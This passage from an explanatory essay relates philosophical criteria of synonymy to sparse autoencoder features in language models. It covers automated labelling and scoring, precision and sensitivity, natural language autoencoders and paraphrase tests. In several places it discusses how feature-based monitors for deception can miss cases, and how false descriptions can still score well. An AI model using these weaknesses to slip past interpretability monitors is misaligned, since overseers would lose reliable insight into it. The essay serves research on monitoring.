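| Same structure (Church) | they have the same construction once abbreviations are written out, and matching parts are synonyms | "fortnight" and "a period of fourteen days" | Church's predicates P and Q |
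| Same role in belief (Putnam's reading of Mates) | exchanging them never changes the truth of any report of belief or doubt | an expression and itself | "fortnight" and "a period of fourteen days" |

The order is approximate. Carnap's criterion separates "fortnight" from "a period of fourteen days", while Church's treats them as the same, so neither criterion is simply finer than the other. Frege's test could belong in either of the last two rows, depending on how much a person must know to understand a word. Stimulus synonymy has no fixed place, because a speaker who learns some anatomy may start to treat two sentences as alike even though they used to have different stimulus meanings.

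Goodman's degrees of likeness need a cut-off to give a yes or a no, while each row of the table gives one directly. That cut-off allows the same drift as in the chain of sentences about the manager and the loss. But degrees can describe the pairs that most people have to deal with, which are rarely exact synonyms and may be alike in one respect and not in another. Linguists who classify paraphrases by type record likenesses of this sort.

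Which criterion to use depends on its purpose. Quine makes this point in his discussion of explication. A person who replaces a vague word with an exact one wants to preserve its use in certain contexts where it was already clear and useful. Two replacements can both do this and differ everywhere else, and either will serve that person's purposes. Someone counting the animals in a nature reserve can count creatures with hearts or creatures with kidneys and get the same total. A vet who wants to know what would happen to an animal born without kidneys has to distinguish the two. A teacher reporting what a pupil believes about animals may need to distinguish even phrases that are textbook definitions of each other.

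## Sorting inputs by what activates the feature

The simplest of the four criteria counts two inputs as expressing the same concept if the feature activates on both. Researchers can apply it without defining synonymy, because it sorts inputs by the model's activations. They still have to label the concept.

### From activating texts to a label

In 2023, OpenAI automated labeling for GPT-2 XL, an older language model. It labeled neurons, the single units inside the model, because SAEs were not yet in common use. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes the procedure. OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through the model and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token. For each neuron, it gave GPT-4 the five excerpts containing the highest activations and their activation values, and GPT-4 wrote a short description.

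Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to SAE features. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 excerpts, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. They used Llama's description as the feature's label. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

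The choice of excerpts affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the excerpts that activated the feature most strongly, the labels were short and specific, but they often didn't fit texts that activated it weakly. Excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths gave labels that covered more of these texts, though some were too broad to be very useful.

### Scoring the label

A label implies predictions about new texts, so a researcher can test it. OpenAI's method was simulation, in which a language model reads the label and a new text and predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predictions p:

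r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relation between them. The table gives invented numbers for one sentence and two possible labels.

| | She | drank | coffee | near | the | coffin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
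| Prediction from "references to coffee" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from "words starting with coff" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

For "references to coffee", the numerator is 60 and the two sums in the denominator are 56 and 83.3, so r = 60 / √(56 × 83.3) ≈ 0.88. The other label scores 0.93. The coffee label scores nearly as high, even though it leaves out one of the two words that activate the feature, because the correlation depends mostly on the strongest activation.

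Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed several tests that take less, including detection and fuzzing. In detection, a model reads the label and some whole texts, and judges whether the feature fires anywhere in each text. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Both tests are commonly scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true cases that the model accepts and the share of false cases that it rejects. If the model accepts nine of ten texts on which the feature fires and rejects all ten on which it doesn't, the score is (0.9 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.95, while a model that accepts every text scores 0.5.

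Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost between $3,600 and $18,700, depending on the method. They also had people rate how well 81 labels described the texts that activated the features. The rank correlation between human ratings and automatic scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

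These results make a good case for labelling features with a language model. An SAE can have millions of features, more than any team of people could label by reading examples. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Llama scored about as well as labels written by a person. Researchers can also test each label by using it to predict where the feature activates in texts the labelling model hasn't seen, then discard many of the bad ones. It is harder to catch errors this way in a person's impression of ten examples.

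### What a good score establishes

A perfect score shows that the label and the feature are coextensive on the sample, but other labels may fit equally well. Suppose the sentence in the table ended with "window" instead of "coffin", and the feature did not activate on that word. The labels "references to coffee" and "words starting with coff" would then both score 1, although they differ in meaning. Quine raised the same problem with "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys". Here, one extra example, such as "coffin", would be enough to separate the two labels, but someone has to think of including it.

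Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a feature much like the invented one. They studied SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, had already labelled. A layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" fired on "coffin" as well as on "coffee shop", apparently because it responds to the token "coff". Another, with a label about Morocco, also fired on "morsel" and "morals". A third, supposed to respond to exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fired just as readily on a photographer's exposure settings. The labels may well have fitted most of the texts o4-mini saw, since ordinary English mentions coffee far more often than coffins.

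Other labels failed in ways that are harder to repair. A feature labelled as responding to drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", fired on what followed "cup of" or "drank", including in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" by itself. A feature labelled as referring to climate change was active on almost 97% of tokens. Ronge and colleagues also found three features, in different layers, that were all labelled "references to coffee" but activated in different places on the same passage about coffee. Two features with the same label may therefore sort inputs differently.

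Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such failures are. They also describe a feature in layer 18 that tracked coffee well. It responded to "espresso" as well as "coffee", and to the same passage in German and Japanese. Across four sets of sentences, on subjects ranging from physics to cappuccino, its activation increased as the subject got closer to coffee. It didn't respond to a few specialised words, such as "portafilter".

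A scorer can also get a high score without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the fuzzing results for 500 random GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features and their labels. The software had cut the activating excerpts so that the strongest activation was in the middle, and in 91.3% of them it fell on the ninth of 17 tokens. Chen tried a rule that doesn't use the label and accepts an excerpt whenever its ninth token is marked. The rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the labels. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. When Chen instead placed the marks on the silent excerpts at random, the rule still scored 0.880.

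Chen found no clear sign that the language models were using this shortcut, though only a handful of excerpts could have revealed it. But the result does show that a score of 0.838 is not, by itself, evidence for a label. It is better to compare the score with what the same model gets when given another feature's label. Chen did this for 49 features, using excerpts cut at random positions and a commercial model called Jev. The average simulation score was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. So the labels contained information about their own features, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activation.

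### Precision and sensitivity

A label such as "deception" suggests that the feature fires on deception and only on deception. The two parts of this claim need separate measurements:

- **Precision** is the share of the inputs on which the feature fires that express the concept.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of the inputs expressing the concept on which the feature fires. It equals 1 − m, where m is the miss rate.

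Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of both in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They took each of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons to mean that the neuron activates on "all and only" the texts that refer to the concept. Even the labels to which the GPT-4 method assigned the highest confidence had high error rates.

A list of a feature's top-activating texts gives some evidence about precision, because a reader can check whether each text expresses the concept. Weaker activations may be less precise, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The list gives almost no evidence about sensitivity. If a deception feature doesn't activate on lies told in business emails, those emails won't appear on the list, and a reader can't tell from the other texts that they are missing.

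Detection scoring does include texts on which the feature doesn't fire, but a random sample of these can contain almost none of the cases the feature misses. Imagine a million texts, of which 1,000 involve deception, and a feature that fires on 500 of those and on nothing else. Its precision is 100% and its sensitivity is 50%. A researcher randomly draws 100 texts on which it fires and 100 on which it doesn't. All of the first 100 involve deception. The second 100 come from 999,500 texts, of which only 500 involve deception, so they contain an average of 0.05 deceptive texts. If the scorer recognises deception perfectly, the label "deception" will have an expected balanced accuracy of more than 0.999, even though the feature misses half of all cases. To find the missed cases, the researcher has to search specifically for texts that express the concept but don't activate the feature.

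In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 excerpts that activated each feature, including the 10 that activated it most strongly, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts of the same kind. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it. They left the feature's label out of the prompt because including it in early trials had made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Some labels were apparently too general.

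They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9, and so would have passed a standard check, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth. The correlation between the label's score and the feature's sensitivity was only 0.24.

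To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had simply written bad examples, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that had activated it. The judges, who didn't know which were which, rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the activating examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of genuine activating texts, so the failures were mostly due to the features rather than the texts.

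Sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. One possible cause is that larger SAEs divide a concept among more features.

These averages probably overstate the features' sensitivity. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples and those that often stopped firing when the excerpt was shortened. These exclusions removed 79% of the sample in the million-feature SAEs. Features for deception could easily be among those removed, since deception is uncommon in ordinary text and often takes more than a sentence or two to recognise. The test also measures sensitivity only to texts resembling the known examples, which may be a narrower class than the label describes. A feature that fires on every lie about money and on no other lie could score 100%, and a model shown its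 activating texts might still label it "lying".

### Detection, separation and approximation

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* exactly defines several ways a feature can match a concept by comparing the set of inputs to which the concept applies with the set on which the feature fires. For a group of features, it uses the set of inputs on which all of them fire.

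- **Detection** requires the feature's set to contain the whole concept, apart from cases with zero probability. The feature may also fire on other inputs. (This is a different thing from the detection score described above.)
- **Separation** requires the two sets to be the same within the data.
- **Approximation** requires the two sets to match, up to a stated error, across the whole space of possible activations, including parts of it where the data has no examples.

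Detection therefore means perfect sensitivity, and separation also requires perfect precision. Approximation matters when new inputs might produce activations unlike any in the sample. For example, a feature could separate coffee from everything else in a collection of recipes and still activate on "coffin" in other text.

A single feature sometimes cannot separate a concept from all other inputs because of how their activations are arranged. In the standard type of SAE, each feature has a flat boundary in the space of activations and fires on everything to one side of it. The feature separates a concept only if all of the concept's examples lie on that side and all other inputs lie on the other. When other concepts surround a concept, no flat boundary can separate it, but several features together can. The study tested this on artificial data, using F1, a score that combines precision P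 and sensitivity S as 2PS / (P + S). For a surrounded concept, F1 was 0.405 with the best single feature and 0.887 with seven features.

The same study tested a concept with clear membership, the first letter of a token. It used 168,964 tokens and 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. For each letter in each SAE, the researchers picked the feature that fired on the fewest tokens overall while still firing on at least 70% of those beginning with that letter. The tokens that activated the feature approximately matched the tokens beginning with the letter in only 5% of cases. Most of the features were too broad. For example, the feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Such features seemed to respond to something like the letter being near the start.

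A researcher relying on a standard test could have missed this. A rule written to describe the "b" feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the model's whole vocabulary was only 0.55. The held-out tokens came from the same limited collection as those used to find the rule. The kind of error found also depends on how features are selected. Requiring a feature to fire on 70% of a letter's tokens guarantees reasonable sensitivity, so the errors show up as poor precision. Tian and colleagues started from features with good labels and found poor sensitivity instead.

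### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

All of these methods give one label to a feature and apply it to every input. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that describes a single activation instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, and the researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

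FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. This objective doesn't require readable text, so the researchers first train both models on summaries in which Claude guesses what a language model would attend to in a passage. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the joint training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

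The method suggests another criterion, that two descriptions are equivalent if the reconstructor turns them into the same activation. This seems to offer what Quine was looking for, a test of sameness of meaning that isn't defined in terms of meaning. Some evidence supports it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. The reconstructor can also respond to a difference in meaning. In one experiment, the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in descriptions of a prompt that offered Claude a reward for even numbers. Adding the resulting change in the reconstruction to Claude's activation made Claude choose odd numbers more often.

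Descriptions with the same meaning tend to rebuild nearly the same activation. But a 2026 experiment suggests that descriptions can rebuild nearly the same activation without having the same meaning. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study from the MATS research training programme, trained one autoencoder for the model Qwen2.5-7B in the normal way and another starting from descriptions that Claude had been told to make false. After training, the normal autoencoder had an FVE of 0.70 and the other 0.68. Claude then checked the claims in their descriptions against the original texts, and rated 7.6% of the normal autoencoder's claims as plausible and 0.7% of the other's.

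A description can evidently work as a code. If the verbaliser always produces "a book on exercise" for one kind of fitness advertisement, the reconstructor can learn to associate the phrase with those advertisements even if there is no book. Two descriptions are then equivalent only relative to a particular reconstructor, because one trained from a different initialisation might decode the same words differently. The MATS study offers another explanation. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the final token correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about that token reached an FVE of 0.67. If the reconstruction depends mostly on the final token, a description could be wrong about nearly everything else, including whether anyone is lying, with little effect on the reconstruction.

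The criterion is also too strict in another way. An activation contains information about grammar, style and the likely next word as well as the subject, so two sentences that express the same concept will normally have different activations. And since no reconstruction is exact, "the same activation" has to mean "close enough", which brings back the problem of cut-offs and chains.

The descriptions still have some use. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, reports that they become more informative as the reconstruction improves. In the tests behind that claim, researchers could increasingly use them to recover facts such as a user's occupation. But the proportion of false claims stayed roughly level during training on Claude, and in the MATS experiment the proportion of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. According to Anthropic's figures for Claude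 Opus 4.6, as given in the MATS study, 64% of claims about a text's general theme were plausible, compared with 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and checking them by another method.

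## Sorting inputs by paraphrase

A researcher can start with the inputs that activate a feature and work out what they have in common. In a paraphrase test, the researcher instead starts with two texts that say the same thing in different words and checks whether the feature treats them alike. This doesn't require a definition of synonymy, but the texts must be paraphrases, and linguists apply that word to many pairs that differ somewhat in meaning.

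### What counts as a paraphrase

Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, distinguish strict paraphrases, which mean exactly the same as the original, from quasi-paraphrases, which mean approximately the same. In one of their examples, a school says that its buses "seat" 40 students each. Bhagat and Hovy accept "cram in" as a quasi-paraphrase of "seat", although it suggests that the students are uncomfortable. They also accept "might accommodate", which leaves open the possibility that a bus is too small for 40 students.

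"What Is a Paraphrase?" (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) lists 25 kinds of change that can turn a sentence into a quasi-paraphrase, meaning one with roughly the same meaning, but doesn't define how close the two meanings have to be. The changes include replacing a word with a synonym, making an active sentence passive and rounding a number. To see how common each kind is, Bhagat and Hovy labelled the differences in 60 sentence pairs. Half came from a collection of Chinese texts that several translators had each put into English, and half from a Microsoft collection of news sentences. Synonym swaps made up 37% of the changes in the translations and 19% in the news. Changes that rely on outside knowledge, such as writing "Bush" for "the government", made up 6% in the translations and 32% in the news. A feature's invariance score therefore depends on where the paraphrases come from. A feature that is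 stable under synonym swaps but not under changes that rely on outside knowledge would score much higher on the translations.

Bhagat and Hovy also tested nearly all of these changes, applying each to ten sentences and asking two people whether the results were paraphrases. On average, the judges accepted 95% of the synonym swaps and 85% of the changes between active and passive. They accepted 75% of the converses, in which the new sentence describes the same event from the other party's side. When a device replaced the person operating it, as in "the plane took off" for "the pilot took off", they accepted only 30%. Percentages based on ten sentences are rough, but the judges sometimes rejected even synonym swaps and changes between active and passive.

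*ETPC* (Kovatchev, Martí and Salamó, 2018) examines failures of this kind more closely by labeling all 5,801 sentence pairs in the Microsoft collection, including 1,901 that earlier judges had decided were not paraphrases. It extends an existing typology that groups changes by level of language, from spelling and word endings up to inference, and it records whether each type preserves the meaning. Of the 27 types, 11 can either preserve it or change it. In one pair, a man "beat" cancer in the first sentence and "battled" it in the second. The verbs are similar and play the same part in their sentences, but a person can battle cancer and lose. In another pair, a ship's owners offer "the cargo" for sale in one sentence and "the explosives" in the other. These words are not synonyms, but in context they refer to the same goods. The type of change is therefore not enough to decide whether a pair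 is suitable for a test.

The table lists the main types of paraphrase and what each implies for a feature. A content concept here means one that depends only on what a text says, such as company takeovers or air travel. All the examples except the one about the cargo come from Bhagat and Hovy.

| Type of change | Example | Should a feature for a content concept stay constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym swap | "Google bought YouTube" / "Google acquired YouTube" | Yes |
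| Active to passive | "Pat loves Chris" / "Chris is loved by Pat" | Yes |
| Converse | "Google bought YouTube" / "YouTube was sold to Google" | Yes, if the concept covers the whole transaction |
| Change of specificity | "Pat is flying in this weekend" / "Pat is flying in this Saturday" | Yes for air travel, no for Saturdays |
| Swap that depends on context | "the cargo" / "the explosives" | Yes for sales; for explosives, only if the earlier text gives the contents of the cargo |
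| Inference from world knowledge | "The government declared victory in Iraq" / "Bush declared victory in Iraq" | Yes for military victory, not necessarily for George W. Bush |
| Inference about a likely outcome | "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" / "Google bought YouTube" | Yes for takeovers in general, no for completed takeovers |

A feature should stay constant on a pair if both sentences express its concept or if neither does. Strict paraphrases meet this condition for every content concept. Quasi-paraphrases have to be checked for each concept, and broad concepts will pass more often than narrow ones. Bhagat and Hovy suggest that researchers list the acceptable paraphrases for each application. A list for testing a feature would have to depend on the feature's label.

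### Why passing is necessary but not sufficient

Suppose C is a content concept and x and y are strict paraphrases. Since x and y mean the same thing, C(x) = C(y). If the feature's output F matches C on both texts, then F(x) = F(y). So a feature that fires on only one of the texts must misclassify at least one of them. This makes the test unusually easy to apply, because it can reveal an error even when nobody has decided whether either text expresses the concept.

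The argument applies only to concepts that depend on content. The activation of a feature for politeness, rhyme or the passive voice should change when somebody rewords a sentence. For deception, the rewording must also leave the surrounding situation unchanged.

Passing the test establishes much less than failing it. Suppose we have ten sentences with different meanings and many strict paraphrases of each. A feature is perfectly invariant if it fires on either all or none of the sentences in each group. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such patterns, and only one matches a given concept. The others include firing on every sentence and firing on none. Adding more paraphrases of the same ten sentences doesn't eliminate any of these patterns, and adding an eleventh sentence with a new meaning doubles their number. To rule out the wrong patterns, we have to decide which groups express the concept, and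 that requires something other than paraphrase.

### Measuring overlap between two texts

Rewording a sentence nearly always changes its meaning a little, which makes a failed test hard to interpret. Karne avoided this problem in two studies by writing the same text in both Serbian scripts, which changes the tokens completely but keeps the wording and meaning the same.

Both studies begin with whole sets of features. Let A(x) be the set of SAE features that are active on text x. The Jaccard overlap of two texts is the number of features active on both, divided by the number active on at least one:

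J(x, y) = |A(x) ∩ A(y)| / |A(x) ∪ A(y)|

The Jaccard overlap (J) of two sets of features is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If each text activates 15 features and 10 are the same, there are 20 different features in total and J = 10/20 = 0.50. An overlap of 0.50 between sets of equal size therefore means that each set shares two thirds of its features with the other.

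*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, March 2026) used 30 sentences, each with a rewording and an unrelated sentence. Karne ran them through five of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The same Serbian sentence in the two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with about 0.54 for a sentence and its rewording in the same script, and 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts.

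A model could have learned to associate the same sentence in both scripts by seeing both versions on the web. But it would rarely have seen a sentence in one script next to a paraphrase in the other, and those pairs still had an overlap of 0.47. Larger models also treated the scripts more alike. The overlap for the same sentence in both scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while the overlap for unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21, so the larger models weren't simply activating the same features on all Serbian text.

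Thirty sentences is a small sample. In June 2026, Karne published a study of 300 sentences from a collection of news, travel and educational texts with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. The table gives the average overlap across all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. The last column converts each overlap into the share of features the two texts have in common, assuming that both activate the same number.

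| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | English and reworded English | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% |
| Script, language and wording | English and reworded Russian | 0.39 | 56% |
| Script, language, wording and meaning | English and unrelated Russian | 0.13 | 23% |

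The last two rows are the best evidence that SAE features respond to meaning. An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation share no words or letters, but their features overlap three times as much as those of an unrelated pair. The overlap reaches 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Still, by this estimate, a sentence and its translation differ in almost half of their features, so much of what the SAE detects isn't the meaning of the sentence.

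Surprisingly, rewording an English sentence changes more features than replacing every letter of a Serbian one. This may be partly because both studies recorded only the features active on the last token. Changing the script keeps every word in place, while rewording can move the important words closer to the end or further from it. Karne reports that averaging over all the tokens kept the four comparisons in the same order but made the gaps between real pairs and their baselines less clear.

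### From overlap to labels

A high overlap doesn't show that any particular label is accurate. In the second part of the June study, the label test mentioned earlier, features that had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence often didn't fire on the Serbian one.

The difference between English and Serbian was largest deep in the model. Between layer 16 and layer 53, the miss rate fell from 14.8% to 7.3% for English rewordings and rose from 21.0% to 30.1% for Serbian translations. The miss rates for the two Serbian scripts were almost equal at layer 16, but at layer 53 the rate for Cyrillic was 1.35 times the rate for Latin.

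Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text that the model saw most often in training. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages in a large public archive, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. By one estimate, about 70% of written Serbian is in Latin script. The miss rates are lower for the more common kinds of text. But with only three languages, this pattern could have other causes, and Karne didn't test the explanation by training models on different mixtures of text.

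Several features of the design affect how much weight the numbers can bear:

- **Selection.** Karne treats the gap between English and Serbian as an upper bound, because the choice of features favoured English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is safer, because Karne didn't use either to select features.
- **Last-token reading.** A feature labelled "political leaders" missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence that begins with the name Hu. It may have fired on the name and then gone silent before the end. A monitor that reads every token could have caught it.
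- **Languages.** Serbian is closely related to Russian. The miss rates might be higher for a language that resembles neither Russian nor English.
- **Paraphrase quality.** Native speakers accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases without changes, 90.7% of the Russian and 70.7% of the Serbian. They usually corrected only one to three words, and the corrected pairs gave similar results to the rest.

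The paraphrases that needed correction had all passed an automatic similarity check. Anyone who relied on that check alone would have left unnatural or inaccurate sentences in nearly 30% of the Serbian pairs and counted some of the resulting differences as faults in the features. These sentences don't explain the 30.1% miss rate, which Karne measured on professional translations. Replacing those translations with paraphrases of them changed the Serbian miss rates by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

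### Whole sets and single features

Neither the overlap nor the miss rate determines the other. Suppose two deceptive texts each activate 15 features and share 14 of them. The overlap is 14/16, or about 0.88, but the feature for deception could be the one that activates on only one text, and a monitor that uses it would then miss the other. If the texts share only the deception feature, the overlap is 1/29, or about 0.03, but the monitor would still detect deception in both.

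Karne found an overlap of 0.63 between an English sentence and its rewording, which implies that about 23% of the features in one are absent from the other. The features with content labels were absent from only about 10% of English rewordings, averaged over the four layers tested. Those features had already persisted through translation into Russian, so it makes sense that they were more stable than the average feature.

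*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) reports cases where feature overlap seems to follow something other than meaning. Mei and Ma changed each of 1,000 short prompts, including one about a woman called Maya buying tickets for a jazz concert, in six ways. They then measured the features active at the end of a phrase that stayed the same in every version. The study covered 27 SAEs from eight language models.

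| Change to the prompt | Example | Overlap with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | a sentence about an office window comes first | 0.38 |
| Distracting context | a note about bicycles, which the model should ignore, comes first | 0.36 |
| Instruction added | a request to restate and answer comes first | 0.39 |
| Format added | the word "Prompt:" comes first | 0.38 |
| Punctuation | an extra comma | 0.69 |
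| Word swap | "Olivia" replaces "Maya" | 0.78 |

The overlaps don't rank the six kinds of change by how much they alter the meaning. Changing Maya to Olivia changes who bought the tickets, so the new sentence could be false when the original is true, yet this kind of swap had the highest overlap. Putting "Prompt:" in front of the sentence adds no information about Maya or the concert, and this kind of change more than halved the proportion of features in common.

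Some SAE features should respond to an added sentence, because it is part of the text. The swapped word can also be far from the token where Mei and Ma measured the response. In a smaller model, Pythia-70M, they blocked attention to the added context, which removed more than 90% of the response to it. The features at the end of the phrase were therefore using information from the added text, as expected in a language model.

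Mei and Ma also trained linear classifiers on SAE features to recognise harmful prompts, and changed a separate set of prompts in the same six ways. Between 4.2% and 9.5% of the classifiers' decisions flipped, depending on the model and the change. Changes of the same kinds had brought the average overlap below 0.4, and a researcher who knew only that figure would probably have expected far more decisions to flip.

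### Adding content instead of rewording it

A strict paraphrase keeps all of a text's content. Adding an adjective also keeps the content but introduces something new. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect "yellow shovel" to activate the features for "shovel" along with some for "yellow".

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns. They put each one into a sentence of the form "This is a shovel", then added up to five adjectives one at a time. At each step they looked at the features active on the noun itself and calculated the share of the original features that had disappeared:

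lost share = |A(noun alone) \ A(noun with adjectives)| / |A(noun alone)|

The numerator counts features that were active on the noun alone but are no longer active once adjectives are added. Unlike the Jaccard overlap, this measure ignores new features, so it doesn't penalise the SAE for responding to "yellow". The lost share was typically 20% to 60%, and it rose with the number of adjectives. The pattern was similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In a simulation where the researchers built the activations from known directions, wide enough SAEs mostly kept the original features, so such losses aren't inevitable with this method.

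It is less clear how many of the lost features were about shovels. In "This is a shovel", the noun comes straight after "a", and in "This is a yellow shovel" it comes after an adjective. A feature for nouns that directly follow "a" should be inactive in the second sentence, and the lost share would count it as lost. Bolik and colleagues checked the automatic labels of the lost features, but these scored slightly worse than the labels of the features that remained, which makes it hard to say what the lost features had been detecting. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, which suggests that the model had often already computed the information and no longer carried it in the same form. The result is still evidence against assuming that a description activates the combined features of its parts. The researchers caution that it may not apply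 to paraphrases.

Bolik and colleagues also compared feature overlap with human judgements of typicality. People consider some members of a category more typical than others, such as a robin compared with a penguin among birds. For each category, the researchers ranked the members by the Jaccard overlap between their features and those of the category's name, then compared this ranking with the human one. For most categories the correlation was close to zero. Comparing the full activations instead of the SAE features had also failed to reproduce the human rankings, so the SAE isn't the only cause of the mismatch.

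This matters if we want to use overlap to measure how alike two meanings are, the question Goodman proposed asking instead of whether they are the same. It matters less for a single feature labelled "birds", which should fire on both penguins and robins because both are equally birds. The feature could fire on both even if "penguin" and "bird" had few other features in common.

### A shared concept with no shared content

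All of these tests compare texts that have at least some content in common. Many concepts also apply to texts that have none. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied one such concept, answerability, meaning whether a model has the information it needs to answer a question. These are three of their unanswerable inputs, slightly shortened:

- a passage about mergers between German schools, with a question about a school year that the passage doesn't give
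- the equations n = 17 and u = 38, followed by "n * t ="
- an article that mentions an actor called Tania Scott, with a question about how old the actor is

No rewording would turn one of these inputs into another, but changing a single letter in the second, from t to u, makes it answerable. Replacing Tania Scott with the famous actor Gerard Butler makes the third answerable, because the model has probably learned Butler's age. So whether an input is answerable can depend on what the model has learned as well as on the text, much as whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes.

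Heindrich and colleagues used 2,000 questions about short passages to find the SAE features in Gemma 2 that best predicted answerability, then tested those features on other kinds of question. On new questions of the original kind, the best features were right about 80% of the time, and a probe trained on the same data about 90%. Several of the features also did well on the equations. Only a few did well on the actors, and they did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. The probe also did badly on the actors, so the problem isn't confined to SAEs. Heindrich and colleagues say that across the whole study, the features' performance on new kinds of question ranged from almost random to better than the probes.

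Combining several features made predictions more accurate on the original kind of question, but on the other kinds the combination did no better than the best single feature. Features found using the yes-or-no questions instead often did considerably worse on other datasets. Each unanswerable example in the yes-or-no set paired a question with a passage from a similar example, so the set illustrated only one way a question can be unanswerable.

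At an earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues did find features that worked well for the equations and others that worked well for the actors, but these were not the features they had selected using the passage questions. Someone who labelled the best feature for the passage questions "unanswerable question" and tested it only on rewordings of those questions might have found it stable, and would have had no reason to look for the others. The researchers suggest that different features worked for different inputs partly because SAEs divide a complex concept among several narrower features.

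## How finely concepts are divided

A lie about money and a lie about test results are both examples of "deception", but only the first is an example of "financial deception". Both concepts are valid, so an equivalence criterion has to specify how finely it divides inputs, as well as what the inputs in each class have in common. The classes an SAE finds depend on the number of features in its dictionary, how few of them can be active at once (the sparsity), and the random seed, which determines its starting weights. An SAE therefore doesn't settle which classes the model itself uses.

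### Splitting

A larger SAE trained on the same activations often has several narrower features in place of one broad feature from a smaller SAE, which is called feature splitting. For example, a feature for mathematics might become separate features for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied feature splitting in *A is for Absorption* using the first letters of tokens, because it is clear which tokens belong to each class. In one SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, they found one feature for tokens that begin with a capital L and another for tokens that begin with a lowercase l.

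To detect a split, Chanin and colleagues train a simple classifier on the single best feature for a letter and then on the best two. If the second feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count the letter as split. They don't think splitting is necessarily a problem, because a researcher who wants every L can use both features. That is fair when the pieces are easy to list, as with the uppercase and lowercase forms of a letter, but someone who finds a feature for lies about money may not know how many other features for lying to look for.

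### Absorption

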